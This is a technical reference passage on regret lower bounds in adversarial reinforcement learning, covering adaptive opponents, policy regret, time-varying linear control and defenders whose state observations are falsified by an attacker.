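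An opponent with memory can make the problem hard even if it follows the same strategy in every episode. Each time, it draws a string of bits, plays them and then plays the matching label. Finding the best response to this opponent is as hard as learning parity with noise, because its last move depends on all its earlier ones and the state doesn't record them. Against a fixed Markov policy, the learner would face an ordinary MDP and could learn the best response efficiently.

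An opponent without memory can produce the same difficulty by drawing all the strings in advance and playing a different Markov policy in each episode. Achieving sublinear regret is then as hard as solving noisy parity. Bai and colleagues credit this result to earlier work by Goran Radanovic and colleagues.

Finding an equilibrium of a zero-sum Markov game is easier than finding a best response. An equilibrium is a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by deviating alone. For self-play, Bai and colleagues give an efficient algorithm that finds an equilibrium to within ε in about H^6·S(A + B)/ε² episodes, ignoring logarithmic factors, where B is the number of the opponent's actions. If the conjecture holds, no efficient learner has sublinear regret against every opponent, so the natural design for such an algorithm, in which two learners of this kind play each other, cannot work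 in general.

### An earlier proof that failed

Even-Dar, Kakade and Mansour (2005) made the first attempt at a hardness proof in *Experts in a Markov Decision Process*. They tried to prove a stronger result by deriving hardness from P ≠ NP, the standard assumption that some problems with easily checked solutions have no efficient algorithm. They encoded a logical formula whose clauses each had three variables. Each variable had its own state, and the learner's action there set the variable to true or false. For each clause, the dynamics moved the learner through the variables' states and gave a reward if one of its actions satisfied the clause.

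A fixed policy in this world is an assignment of truth values, and the best policy satisfies as many clauses as possible. If P ≠ NP, no efficient algorithm can guarantee an assignment that exceeds 7/8 of that maximum by any constant margin, however small. Even-Dar and colleagues therefore concluded that no efficient learner could guarantee more than 7/8 of the best policy's reward.

But an online learner only has to choose an action in its current state, not produce an assignment, and it can use what it has just seen of the dynamics. In an early version of their paper, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues pointed out that the proof assumed the learner fixed a deterministic policy before seeing its state, and they still listed efficient learning as an open problem. In the published version, they add the parity argument and report that the claim by Even-Dar and colleagues has since been retracted.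 The parity argument does not need the fixed-policy assumption because it uses only the learner's final state as a prediction, however the learner arrived there.

### How far the hardness reaches

Proving the conjecture would also prove P ≠ NP, so the parity result is likely to remain conditional for a long time, although Schlisselberg and colleagues state it without the condition. The reduction also works in only one direction, so a fast algorithm for noisy parity would remove this argument for hardness but wouldn't by itself provide an efficient learner.

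The result concerns the worst case and how running time grows, so small problems can still be solved. The reduction also does not rule out weaker guarantees. In the parity game, random choices earn about half a point per episode, and no policy can earn more than one point. An efficient algorithm that always achieved, say, 45% of the best policy's reward would therefore not contradict the conjecture.

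Hardness also requires the adversary to control both the dynamics and the rewards. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues show that an efficient algorithm can handle adversarial graphs if each edge has random losses from a fixed distribution and the learner sees each graph before choosing a path. The expected loss of a path is then the sum of the average losses on its edges. These averages are the same in every graph, so the learner can estimate them edge by edge. Its regret is of order n³√T for a graph with n nodes, even compared with the best path in each episode.

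The problem can still be manageable when an adversary controls both the graphs and the losses, provided it reuses a small number of graphs. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues give an efficient algorithm whose regret over T episodes grows in proportion to √T times the number of distinct graphs. The regret is sublinear if that number grows more slowly than √T, which is 1,000 when T is one million. The hardness proof requires a number of graphs proportional to T. The paper leaves open what an efficient algorithm can achieve between these two cases.

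The same paper's upper bound for a single unbroken stream of play, where T counts steps, relies on the world forgetting its past quickly. Otherwise a change of policy could have lasting after-effects, because the new policy begins wherever the old one has led. To state this assumption, called uniform mixing, let d and d′ be any two probability distributions over states, and let P be the matrix of transition probabilities under any deterministic policy and any dynamics the adversary may choose. The assumption is that

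‖dP − d′P‖₁ ≤ e^(−1/τ) × ‖d − d′‖₁,

where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences and τ is a constant. With τ = 5, for example, the gap between two distributions shrinks by at least 18% per step.

The algorithm is a version of Hedge that rarely changes its policy. If the benchmark set contains N policies, the probability of a switch at any step is at most √(ln N / T), and

expected regret ≤ (4 + 2τ²)·√(T ln N) + ln N.

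The τ² term comes from the after-effects of switching. With τ = 5 and a thousand policies, the bound guarantees an average regret of at most about 0.014 per step after 100 million steps. The number of states doesn't appear in the bound, so a learner can compete with a short list of policies even when there are very many states, if it can calculate what each policy would have earned. If the benchmark includes every policy, the algorithm again has exponentially many weights to update.

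The parity game violates the mixing assumption, because a bit of 0 leaves Even and Odd exactly as far apart as before. The hardness proof therefore doesn't cover worlds that mix quickly. When the benchmark includes every policy, the upper bound doesn't provide an efficient algorithm for those worlds either, so the two results leave that case unsettled.

Schlisselberg and colleagues restrict the adversary differently, letting it control the dynamics at only Λ of the H steps. One of their algorithms then runs in time polynomial in S^Λ, A^Λ, T and H, which is feasible when Λ is small. They leave open whether a learner with full information could achieve the best possible regret in time exponential only in Λ.

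## Settings where regret stays linear however long the learner plays

A learner facing the combination lock or the parity game eventually matches the best policy if it has enough episodes or computing power. In other settings it never does, either because an early mistake leaves it worse off in every later round or because the benchmark depends on information it cannot get.

### An opponent that never forgets the first move

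The simplest case has N options and no states, but the adversary may set each round's losses according to everything the learner has done so far. Ordinary regret ignores how the adversary would have reacted to the benchmark option, so Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, propose policy regret instead. Let f_t(x_1, …, x_t) be the loss in round t after the choices x_1 to x_t, and let X_1, …, X_T be the learner's actual choices. Then

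policy regret = E[f_1(X_1) + … + f_T(X_1, …, X_T)] − min over y of [f_1(y) + f_2(y, y) + … + f_T(y, …, y)].

The second bracket is the loss the learner would have had if it had played y from the start and the adversary had reacted to that. If the adversary is oblivious, the two measures are the same.

No learner can guarantee sublinear policy regret against every adversary of this kind. In the proof, the adversary picks an option y that the learner chooses first with some probability p above zero. All options have a loss of 0 in the first round. In each later round, they all have a loss of 1 if the learner began with y, and 0 if it didn't. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while always choosing any one option other than y would give a loss of 0. With ten options, at least one has p ≥ 1/10, so the adversary can make the policy regret over 1,000 rounds at least 99.9. The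 ordinary regret is zero because, within each round, all options have the same loss.

A learner with many options can make p small by choosing its first option at random. The adversary then does better with the reverse trap described earlier, which rewards the learner only if it began with one secret option. If the adversary makes this the option the learner is least likely to begin with, a learner with ten options misses it at least 90% of the time, and its policy regret over 1,000 rounds is at least 899.

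Low ordinary regret can even result from bad play. Arora and colleagues describe an algorithm that finds an action after which the adversary always gives every option a loss of 1 in the next round. The algorithm then repeats that action, and its regret stays constant because the alternatives it is compared with do just as badly.

*Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) examines whether, conversely, low policy regret guarantees low ordinary regret. A repeated prisoner's dilemma shows that it doesn't. Suppose the opponent cooperates in the first round and then copies the learner's previous move. Each round, the learner earns 0.6 if both cooperate, 0.2 if both defect, 1 if it alone defects and 0 if it alone cooperates. Over 1,000 rounds, always cooperating earns 600 and always defecting earns 200.8. A learner that always cooperates therefore has zero policy regret, but its ordinary regret is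 400 because defecting against the same cooperative moves would have earned 1,000. A learner that always defects has zero ordinary regret and a policy regret of 399.2.

### What bounded memory restores

The opponent in the prisoner's dilemma remembers only one move, so the learner can still recover from a bad start. More generally, Arora and colleagues show that a learner can achieve sublinear policy regret when the loss depends only on its current choice and the m choices before it. The learner divides the T rounds into blocks of τ rounds and plays one option throughout each block. At the end of a block, it passes the average loss to an ordinary bandit algorithm such as EXP3, which chooses the option for the next block.

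After the first m rounds of a block, the adversary remembers only the current option. The losses are then the same as if the learner had played that option from the start. The earlier rounds of each block may be misleading, but there are only about Tm/τ of them in total. If the bandit algorithm has regret R(J) over J rounds,

policy regret ≤ τ·R(T/τ) + Tm/τ + τ.

Longer blocks reduce the second term but leave the bandit algorithm with fewer rounds to learn from. For EXP3, the best block length grows like T^(1/3), and the policy regret grows like T^(2/3). With two options, m = 1 and a million rounds, blocks of 47 rounds keep the policy regret below about 43,000, or 0.043 per round. The argument only works when blocks are longer than m, so it fails if the adversary's memory grows as fast as T.

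A learner that sees only its own losses cannot in general achieve √T regret. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, show that T^(2/3) is the best possible rate, up to logarithmic factors, when the learner incurs a penalty each time it switches options and the losses may drift. A switching penalty is a mild case of an adversary with m = 1, since the penalty depends only on whether the last two choices differ.

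### Opponents that react to whole policies

In a Markov game, the opponent can react to the learner's entire policy. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies an opponent that chooses its policy for each episode after seeing the learner's policies up to and including the current one. The learner sees the opponent's actions during play. In this model, an opponent with a memory of one reacts only to the learner's current policy.

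| Opponent | Policy regret | Can the learner catch up? |
|---|---|---|
| Remembers all past policies | Order T | Never |
| Ignores the learner but may change its policy in every episode | At least √T times a factor exponential in H | After exponentially many episodes |
| Reacts to the current policy by a fixed rule | At least order min(T, A^(HS)) | After exponentially many episodes |
| Reacts to the current policy by a fixed, consistent rule | Order √T, polynomial in S, A and H | Yes |

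The linear bound uses the same trap as before, but with whole policies instead of single options. The second row gives the known exponential bound for episodic problems.

In the construction for the third row, the game passes through the same states whatever the players do. The learner earns 1 at the end of an episode if the opponent plays a particular last action, and the opponent does so only when the learner follows one secret policy. With two states, two actions and ten steps, the learner has 1,048,576 deterministic policies and fails about 524,000 times on average before finding the secret one. It can then earn 1 in every episode, so its regret stops growing. Seeing the opponent's full policy after each episode wouldn't speed up the search, because the response to one policy gives no information about the response to another.

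Consistency requires the opponent's behaviour at a given state and step to depend only on what the learner's policy does there. The learner in the example then has HSA = 40 responses to learn instead of more than a million. The main term of Nguyen-Tang and Arora's regret bound is H²·√(SAB·T·ln|Π|), up to logarithms, where B is the number of opponent actions and |Π| is the number of learner policies. Even with 2^1000 policies, √(ln|Π|) is only about 26.

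Against an opponent with a longer memory, the learner must know an upper bound on m. It plays each test policy for m − 1 episodes before collecting data, so that the opponent no longer remembers the previous policy. The regret is still of order √T, but the bound gets worse if some states are reachable only with very low probability. Nguyen-Tang and Arora could not determine whether this is unavoidable. Their algorithms also search the learner's entire policy set, which is impractical when the set is exponentially large. If the opponent is only approximately consistent, with a deviation of up to ζ, the bound gains a term of order ζT, which is linear in T for any fixed ζ.

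Nguyen-Tang and Arora argue that a self-interested opponent would naturally behave consistently, but this seems doubtful for one that plans ahead. Suppose an attacker chooses which of two servers to move to at step 1, and the defender chooses which one to guard at step 2. Two defence policies can be identical at step 1 but guard different servers at step 2. An attacker that knows the policy will move to the server that will be unguarded, so its first move differs between the two policies, whereas consistency would require the same first move against both.

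*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* extends the positive result to games in which both players receive only partial signals about the state. The opponent again remembers m episodes and follows a fixed response rule, but the result needs two further assumptions. First, the opponent's behaviour must vary smoothly with the learner's policy. When that policy changes, the opponent's response at each step can change by at most L times the change in the prediction it would make of the learner's current action from its own observations. Second, any two different models of the world must lead to at least a minimum difference in what the learner observes over the next few steps.

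The algorithm plays one policy for a whole block of episodes, with each block at most twice as long as the one before. It ends a block early if the data contradict the model behind that policy. The policy regret is of order √T for fixed problem parameters, plus a term mH·log T for the time the opponent takes to forget old policies. The paper proves a lower bound of order √(dT), where d measures how many policies in a row can each reveal a new error in the learner's model. This bound holds even if the opponent has no memory and never changes its behaviour.

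An extension covers opponents whose memory is unlimited but fades geometrically. If an episode's influence halves with each new episode, it falls below a millionth of its original size after 20 episodes. Linear regret therefore comes from a memory in which the first episode never loses its weight. The extension still doesn't cover the attacker in the server example. Both defence policies lead the attacker to predict the same action at step 1, so the smoothness condition would require it to respond to both in the same way.

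### Linear systems that change faster than the learner can measure them

Regret can also stay linear when the adversary is oblivious and mistakes have no lasting effect. Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems*, prove this for linear control, where the state x_t and the learner's input u_t are lists of numbers and

x_(t+1) = F_t·x_t + G_t·u_t + w_t.

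The learner does not know the matrices F_t and G_t or the disturbance w_t, all of which may change at every step. It has a single run of T steps, in which it tries to minimise a cost that depends on the state and the learner's input.

In the construction for the lower bound, F_t is zero, so the state depends only on the most recent input and disturbance. Two parts of the state matter, y and z, and the learner controls them with the inputs u and v:

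y_(t+1) = u_t − ω_(t−1)

z_(t+1) = β_t·v_t − ω_t

The cost of each step is |y_t| + z_t² + v_t². At every step, the adversary draws β_t uniformly between 1 − σ and 1 + σ and sets ω_t to 1 + σ/24 or 1 − σ/24 with equal probability. The number σ, at most 1/8, determines how much the system varies.

To keep y at zero, the learner has to set u_t equal to ω_(t−1). Its only information about ω_(t−1) at that point is z_t = β_(t−1)·v_(t−1) − ω_(t−1). Suppose σ = 0.1, the learner played v = 0.5 and now sees z = −0.5. Either ω was 1.0042 and β was 1.0083, or ω was 0.9958 and β was 0.9917. Both are equally likely, so the learner's best choice is u = 1, which misses by 0.0042. With these numbers, about 92% of observations are ambiguous in this way. The learner finds out the true ω from y one step later, too late to use it.

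Playing v = 0 would make z reveal ω exactly, but it would add about 0.5 per step to the loss z² + v², which is lowest when v is about 0.5. That increase is more than 100 times the amount by which knowing ω would reduce the loss.

Minasyan and colleagues prove that every algorithm has regret of order Tσ in this construction. With σ = 0.1, their argument gives regret of at least 2,080 over a million steps. If the cost contains y² instead of |y|, the bound falls to order Tσ², which is still linear in T.

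The benchmark here is a class of controllers that calculate each input as a fixed linear combination of recent disturbances. The bound also applies to controllers that use the states that would have occurred without any control, because the two classes coincide when F_t is zero. The best controller sets u_t to ω_(t−1), which it can read from the previous disturbance, and keeps v at about 0.5. The learner could not play this controller even if it knew the exact formula, because it cannot infer the disturbance from what it observes. In the episodic problems of the earlier sections, the learner could have played the benchmark policy at any time and only had to identify it.

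Linear regret arises here because the system is both unknown and changing. If the learner knew β, it could calculate ω from z. Paula Gradu, Elad Hazan and Edgar Minasyan had already obtained sublinear regret for known systems that change over time. If the system were unknown but fixed, the learner could estimate it from repeated measurements.

Minasyan and colleagues also give an algorithm that is useful when the system varies less. It divides time into short blocks and tests the system with random inputs in a small fraction of them, about 1% when T is a million. In the other blocks it controls the system and uses the resulting estimates to improve the controller by gradient descent. Its regret is at most of order T·√V + T^(2/3), up to logarithms and other factors, where V is the average squared deviation of the system's response to inputs from the mean response over the run. The regret is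 therefore sublinear if V tends to zero. A similar bound holds on every interval of the run, with V measured over that interval, so an occasional abrupt change between otherwise fixed systems adds little regret.

Regret can be sublinear, however, for controllers that multiply the observed state by a fixed matrix K. Minasyan and colleagues show that the learner can achieve this by running EXP3 over a fine grid of these matrices, provided that each one keeps the system stable. Average regret falls so slowly that they present the result only as proof that sublinear regret is possible. With three state variables and three inputs, halving the average regret takes about 17 million times as many steps.

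Computation is a further obstacle, because finding a nearly optimal K is NP-hard even if the learner knows the whole future of the system. The proof is modelled on the flawed argument by Even-Dar and colleagues. Minasyan and colleagues acknowledge that an efficient learner might avoid the difficulty by not using such a controller.

Each benchmark gives a different answer, and none is the strongest for all changing systems. For fixed systems the choice hardly matters, because disturbance-based controllers can imitate feedback controllers almost perfectly. For changing systems, Minasyan and colleagues construct a case for each of the three classes in which the best controller in that class has zero cost, while every controller in the other two has a cost proportional to T.

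### A single run without resets

In an episodic problem, a mistake can lose at most the reward of one episode, because the next episode starts afresh. Without resets, one mistake can cause linear regret. Suppose the learner chooses between two doors at the first step. One leads to a room that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a room that gives 0, and neither room has an exit. If the adversary assigns the rooms by a coin toss, the learner chooses wrongly half the time, and its expected regret is about T/2, even if the dynamics never change. With episodes of H steps and the same rooms each time, a learner that chose wrongly would try the other door in the second episode and lose at most H in total.

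The learner's state plays the same role here as the adversary's memory did earlier. Arora and colleagues make a similar comparison with work by Daniil Ryabko and Marcus Hutter, who showed that a learner can eventually do well in environments that allow quick recovery from mistakes. Limiting the adversary's memory allows recovery in much the same way. In principle, the learner could treat the last m choices as a state and use methods for MDPs, but with ten options and m = 6 that would give a million states.

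Regret can stay linear even when no state permanently traps the learner. Minasyan and colleagues give an example in which the state is a single number that starts at 1, and the cost of each step is the square of the state. At each step, the state becomes ρ times its old value, plus or minus the learner's input, with the sign decided by a fair coin after the learner has chosen. When ρ = 1, an input equal to the state either cancels it or doubles it. The expected value of the state stays at 1 whatever the learner does, so the expected cost is at least 1 per step. In hindsight, a fixed rule with the right sign for the first move brings the state to zero immediately and has a total cost of 1. With ρ = 0.9, the state would shrink by itself, and a learner that did nothing would have a total cost of only about 5.3, however long the run lasted.

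*Online learning in Markov decision processes with arbitrarily changing rewards and transitions* (Yu and Mannor, 2009) studies a single run in which both the rewards and the transition probabilities may change arbitrarily. Its algorithms combine online learning with robust control, which prepares for the worst transition probabilities within a given range. They bound regret against alternative policies in hindsight for any sequence of rewards and transitions, but the bound depends on the width of that range. One version works for a learner that sees only its own path. A companion paper, *Arbitrarily modulated Markov decision processes* (2009), gives a computationally efficient method in the style of Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action directly. The method's guarantee depends on how much the transition probabilities vary.

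Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues point out that these upper bounds can grow linearly with time. The bounds don't prove that linear regret is unavoidable, but the two-door example proves it for worlds with traps.

When only the rewards change, *Markov Decision Processes with Arbitrary Reward Processes*, by Yu, Mannor and Shimkin, gives an efficient algorithm for a single run with fixed dynamics whose average regret against every stationary policy tends to zero. The rewards may vary arbitrarily, but not in response to the learner's actions, because the adversary could then use rewards alone to punish the first move forever. No such guarantee can cover worlds with inescapable states, because in the example of the two rooms the adversary could secretly decide which room to reward.

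The mixing assumption of Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues rules out such traps, even when the dynamics change, because it requires the effect of entering the wrong room to fade. Their √T regret bound still grows with the square of the mixing constant τ, so it is weak when recovery is slow. For a benchmark of a thousand policies, the bound falls below the trivial regret of 1 per step after about 20,000 steps if τ = 5, but only after about 28 trillion if τ = 1,000.

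## The lower bound for a defender whose observations are attacked

Many attackers can falsify the readings an operator relies on, but few can change how the system responds to the operator. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, model this as a state-perturbation attack. At each step the attacker sees the true state s and shows the defender a state from a permitted set B(s). The defender acts on the state it is shown, but its action takes effect in s. In their example, the attack changes a car's GPS reading without moving the car, which then hits a wall by following a route that would be safe from the displayed position.

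The set B(s) usually contains states close to s, such as readings within a sensor's margin of error. In each episode, the attacker may choose a new rule for falsifying the state, just as the adversary in the earlier sections chose new dynamics.

### How false readings change the apparent dynamics

The world with two states, Left and Right, shows the connection. "Stay" keeps the defender in Left, "switch" takes it to Right, and being in Right at the second step earns 1 point. Suppose the attacker shows the true state at step 1 and the opposite state at step 2. A defender that switches reaches Right and earns the point but sees Left, so "switch" seems to lead to Left, and Left seems to give the reward. This matches the crossed episode from the first section, in which the adversary swapped both the dynamics and the rewards. By alternating between true and false displays, an attacker can produce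 the same mixture of normal and crossed episodes without changing the actual dynamics or rewards.

In *Beyond Worst-Case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) explain that methods for adversarial rewards don't work for attacked observations because they need the transitions to stay fixed, and the attacker influences the transitions as the defender experiences them.

An attacker that falsifies readings can also destroy information, which changing the dynamics cannot do, by showing the same reading for several states. In the example, the attacker only swaps labels, so the defender could still work out the true state if it knew the rule. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary*, prove that a defender facing a fixed attacker is in a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), an MDP whose state the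 agent sees only through readings. Each reading has a fixed probability in each state, set here by the attacker's rule.

The same paper shows how much a defender gains from knowing the rule. In a small grid world, an attacker that shifts the displayed position by one square makes an otherwise optimal agent run into a trap repeatedly. A planner that knows both the map and the attacker finds a policy that remembers part of its history and earns a nearly perfect reward. A deployed defender usually knows its map much better than it knows its attacker.

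### Preparing for the worst attack or adapting to the actual one

The usual defence is to train against the strongest permitted attack and then deploy the resulting policy unchanged. Let J(π, ν) be the expected reward in an episode when the defender follows policy π and the attacker follows ν. Liu and colleagues measure the quality of such a defence by its exploitability,

Expl(π) = max over π′ of [min over ν of J(π′, ν)] − min over ν of J(π, ν).

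The first term is the highest reward that any policy can guarantee against every permitted attacker, and the second is the reward that π guarantees. An exploitability of zero means no other policy has a better worst case.

Such a policy may do poorly against weaker attacks. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compared standard and worst-case training on four simulated robots. Without an attack, the robots trained for the worst case earned 32% to 72% less reward than those with standard training. HalfCheetah, a running robot, earned 1,412 with worst-case training and 5,048 with standard training. Under the most damaging of six attacks, however, it earned 1,079 with worst-case training and −213 with standard training.

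Li and colleagues attribute this loss to training that gets stuck in mediocre but robust policies. They argue that one policy can be optimal both with and without an attack, as long as no false state the attacker is allowed to show changes which action is best. The lower bounds below rely on attacks that violate this condition.

Worst-case training is also hard to do exactly. *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) shows that an attacker can compute its best attack on a fixed policy in polynomial time, because the attacker's problem is an ordinary MDP. If the attacker can falsify observations, computing even an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard. If the attacker can only alter the true state, the actions or the rewards, the defender can compute an optimal Markov policy efficiently in many cases.

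Liu and colleagues instead propose that the defender adapt during deployment. The defender chooses a policy π_t for each episode based on its earlier rewards, and the attacker chooses any permitted ν_t. Regret is defined as before, with J(π, ν_t) in place of V_t(π), and the benchmark policy may use everything displayed so far in the episode. A defender with low regret would do nearly as well as the best fixed policy, whether the attack was strong, weak or absent.

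### Proposition 4.3 and its proof

Liu and colleagues prove that no defender can guarantee this efficiently. Their Proposition 4.3 fixes any exponent α with 0 ≤ α < 1. It then states that no algorithm can produce policies π_1, …, π_T with

E[Regret(T)] = poly(S, A, H)·T^α

for every sequence of attackers ν_1, …, ν_T. This is the kind of guarantee that the combination lock of Tian and colleagues rules out for changing dynamics. The proposition therefore establishes exponential regret, and it leaves open whether a defender can catch up after exponentially many episodes.

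The proof uses three states called good, bad and dummy, and two actions, also called good and bad. Every episode starts in the good state. The good action keeps the defender there, and the bad action moves it to the bad state for the rest of the episode. The only reward is 1 point for being in the good state at the last step. The attacker shows the defender the dummy state at every step, whatever the true state is.

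The defender thus sees the same thing throughout and learns only at the end whether it made a mistake. Liu and colleagues conclude that this is a bandit problem with 2^H options, one for each sequence of actions, and that the defender needs on the order of 2^H episodes to find a good one. An algorithm with the regret in the proposition would need only polynomially many episodes, which contradicts this. The reward at the last step does not depend on the last action, so only 2^(H−1) sequences differ, but that number is still exponential in H.

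The lower bound holds even if the attacker's set B(s) contains only the true state and one false one. However, Liu and colleagues suggest that it may fail if false states must have dynamics and rewards similar to those of the true states.

### What the proof leaves open

The example as printed is easy to solve because the same action is good at every step, so an algorithm that always plays it has zero regret. A lower bound needs a family of MDPs that differ in which action is good at each step, and the defender must not know which one it faces. *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight* (2023) contains a lock of this kind, in which the good action for each step is chosen at random and the readings before the last step are coin tosses.

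The repair also needs more states. Liu and colleagues define a transition function that is the same at every step, so with only one good and one bad state, the good action must also be the same at every step. A defender would then need at most two attempts, one with each action. Giving each step its own good and bad state lets the good action vary. A lock with 20 steps then has 41 states, including the dummy. The number of states S grows only linearly with H, so a polynomial in S is still a polynomial in H. With this change, the argument works for a defender that doesn't know its environment.

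The proposition allows the attacker to change in every episode, but the proof uses an attacker that never changes. The combination lock of Tian and colleagues, by contrast, needs changing labels, because fixed ones would let the learner correct its mistakes one digit at a time. Here the defender fails even in a fixed environment, because its observations don't give it the information it needs.

Research on POMDPs had already shown that uninformative observations alone can make learning hard. In *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?*, Liu, Chung and colleagues (2022) credit a 2016 paper by Krishnamurthy and colleagues with proving that learning a POMDP can take exponentially many episodes. *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs* (2023) describes a lock with two hidden states, dummy readings and an unknown sequence of correct actions, much like the one in the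 repaired proof. In *Posterior Sampling-based Online Learning for Episodic POMDPs*, Tang, Ye and colleagues (2023) prove a regret lower bound of order √(A^(H−1)·T) for a POMDP that never changes.

Partial blindness is far less harmful. Liu, Chung and colleagues obtain polynomial guarantees when the readings are at least slightly informative, and so do Tang and colleagues. Both measure how informative the readings are by α (unrelated to the exponent above), the smallest singular value of the matrix that gives the probability of each reading in each state. It is zero exactly when two different probability distributions over the states produce the same distribution of readings. An attacker that always shows the dummy gives α = 0, and one that shows it at random 90% of the time and the truth otherwise gives α = 0.1. In the second case, the factor 1/α² in the regret bound of Tang and colleagues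 is 100, but the bound is still polynomial in S, A and H. This guarantee is for a fixed attacker, and an attacker free to choose its rule can choose one with α = 0.

A defender that knows its environment escapes the lock even if it observes nothing, because it knows where each episode starts and which action is good at each step. Finding the best plan is trivial in the lock but can be computationally hard in larger environments, since planning in a known POMDP is PSPACE-complete (at least as hard as any problem in NP).

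This gap matters because defenders usually train in the environment they will later protect, often in a simulator with full access to its rules, so their uncertainty is about the attack. The proof of Proposition 4.3 does not cover this case, because the attacker's rule there is obvious after one look and only the environment is unknown.

### A lower bound for a defender that knows its environment

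In the following construction, which is original to this reference, the secret is part of the attack rather than the environment. An operator passes H stations in each episode. At every station a lamp is on or off at random, and the operator must set a switch to match it. One wrong setting ruins the episode, but the operator finds out only at the end. Before the first episode, an attacker secretly reverses the wiring of some lamps.

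As an MDP, this has two actions, 0 and 1, and four states, each consisting of a track (good or bad) and a bit (0 or 1). Every episode starts on the good track. The defender stays there until its action fails to match the bit, then moves to the bad track for the rest of the episode. A fresh fair coin flip sets the bit in each new state. The reward is 1 if the defender is on the good track at the last step and matches the bit there, and 0 otherwise. The defender knows all these rules.

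The attacker chooses a secret string Z = (z_1, …, z_H) of H bits and keeps it for the whole game. At each step h, the attacker displays the good track, with the true bit if z_h = 0 and the opposite bit if z_h = 1. The permitted set for a good-track state therefore needs to contain only that state and the good-track state with the other bit. For a bad-track state, the set must contain both good-track states.

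The defender's best response is to copy the displayed bit at each step h if z_h = 0 and reverse it if z_h = 1. This policy is Markov in the displayed states and earns 1 in every episode.

A defender that doesn't know Z has to guess it. If it copies the displayed bit at step h, it is guessing that z_h = 0, and if it reverses the bit, it is guessing that z_h = 1. The table shows an episode with H = 3 and Z = 110 in which the defender tests the guess 100.

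| Step | True bit | Displayed bit | Defender's action | True track after the action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, correct | Good |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0, wrong | Bad |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1, correct but too late | Bad |

The defender sees the bits 1, 0, 1, all apparently on the good track, and then receives a reward of 0. If it had guessed correctly, it would have seen the same three states and received a reward of 1.

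The defender learns nothing about Z from the displayed bits. The true bit at step h is a fair coin toss, independent of Z, the track and everything the defender has done, and a fixed reversal leaves it a fair coin toss. The displayed bits are therefore H independent fair coin tosses whatever Z is, and the displayed track never changes. Only the reward depends on Z. It is 1 exactly when all H of the defender's guesses agree with Z, so each episode tests one string out of 2^H. This is true even for a policy with memory, whose guesses can depend on earlier displays.

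Suppose the attacker draws Z uniformly at random. A failed episode eliminates at most one string, so the probability that the defender has succeeded within t episodes is at most t/2^H. Before its first success it loses 1 point per episode compared with the best policy. Adding up the probabilities of failure gives, for any T up to 2^H,

expected regret ≥ T − T(T + 1)/2^(H+1) ≥ (T − 1)/2.

This average over all Z implies that, for every algorithm, at least one fixed Z causes regret this large.

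S = 4 and A = 2 for every H, so the combination lock argument applies again. At T = 2^H, regret of this size exceeds any guarantee of the form p(S, A, H)·T^α with α < 1 once H is large enough. Proposition 4.3 therefore holds even if the defender knows its environment perfectly and knows that the attacker is using one of these 2^H strings.

The closest published construction is in another proof by Liu and colleagues. It also has random states, and the attacker may swap them at any step, but the defender earns a reward at every step. A defender that sees each reward could therefore work out the whole pattern of swaps after one episode. A defender that sees only the total could do so in at most H + 1 episodes by changing one guess at a time. Liu and colleagues use this example to show how many policies a defender must prepare in advance, a result that doesn't depend on how fast the defender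 learns.

The search is exponential only because the attacker hides the defender's mistakes, and more readings from the same compromised sensor wouldn't help. If the attacker left the track visible, every failure before the last step would show which guess was wrong, so the defender would fail at most H times. A trustworthy record of the true states after each episode would help even more, because the defender could compare it with the displayed bits and learn Z after a single episode. *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability* (2023) studies this kind of feedback for POMDPs in general.

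### What a defender cannot be promised

No adaptive defence can guarantee regret that is both polynomial in S, A and H and sublinear in T against every permitted attack on its observations. This is true even if the defender has a perfect model of the environment, or if the attacker never changes its behaviour. Unlimited computing power doesn't make the guarantee possible either, because the defender lacks information about the attack.

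The result still allows a defender to catch up eventually. With ten steps, the construction has 1,024 strings, and a defender that tries them one by one fails about 512 times on average before finding the right one. It then earns 1 point in every later episode against the same attacker. With 20 steps, its chance of finding the string within 1,000 episodes is below 0.1%.

The defender also cannot rely on a policy just because it has low exploitability. Choosing every action at random wins one episode in 2^H against any attacker, and no policy can guarantee more, since the attacker can draw Z at random. Random play therefore has zero exploitability. But it wins just as rarely when nobody is attacking, even though a defender that trusted the display would win every time in that case.

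A defender can have low regret and still be unsafe. Suppose there are 1,000 episodes of 30 steps each, and the attacker draws a new string for every episode. The defender will almost certainly lose all of them, but its regret is only about 1 point, because even the best fixed policy in hindsight is expected to win only about one episode.

Learning over many episodes may be of little use where a single failure is unacceptable, even if the regret is low. *On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (2024) uses the example of autonomous driving to raise this objection to the method of Liu and colleagues, which adapts over 800 complete episodes. The paper recommends reassessing the situation at every step instead. That can help when the readings contain some evidence of the attack, but in the construction above, the defender knows no more about Z at the last step of an episode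 than at the first.

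## Whether small perturbations and Lipschitz dynamics remove the hardness

In the hard examples so far, a false reading pointed to a state that behaved quite differently from the true one. With real sensors, an attacker often has to keep false readings close to the truth, because larger errors would stand out. If nearby states also behave alike, and small errors do not grow during the episode, a slightly false reading does little damage. This limits how much the defender can lose, but in general it does not help the defender learn the attack faster.

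### Few options or small distances

Two ways to bound an attack on observations are to limit how many false states the attacker can choose from and to limit how far each one lies from the true state. Limiting the number isn't enough to remove the hardness, since Proposition 4.3 holds even with one false state for each true one.

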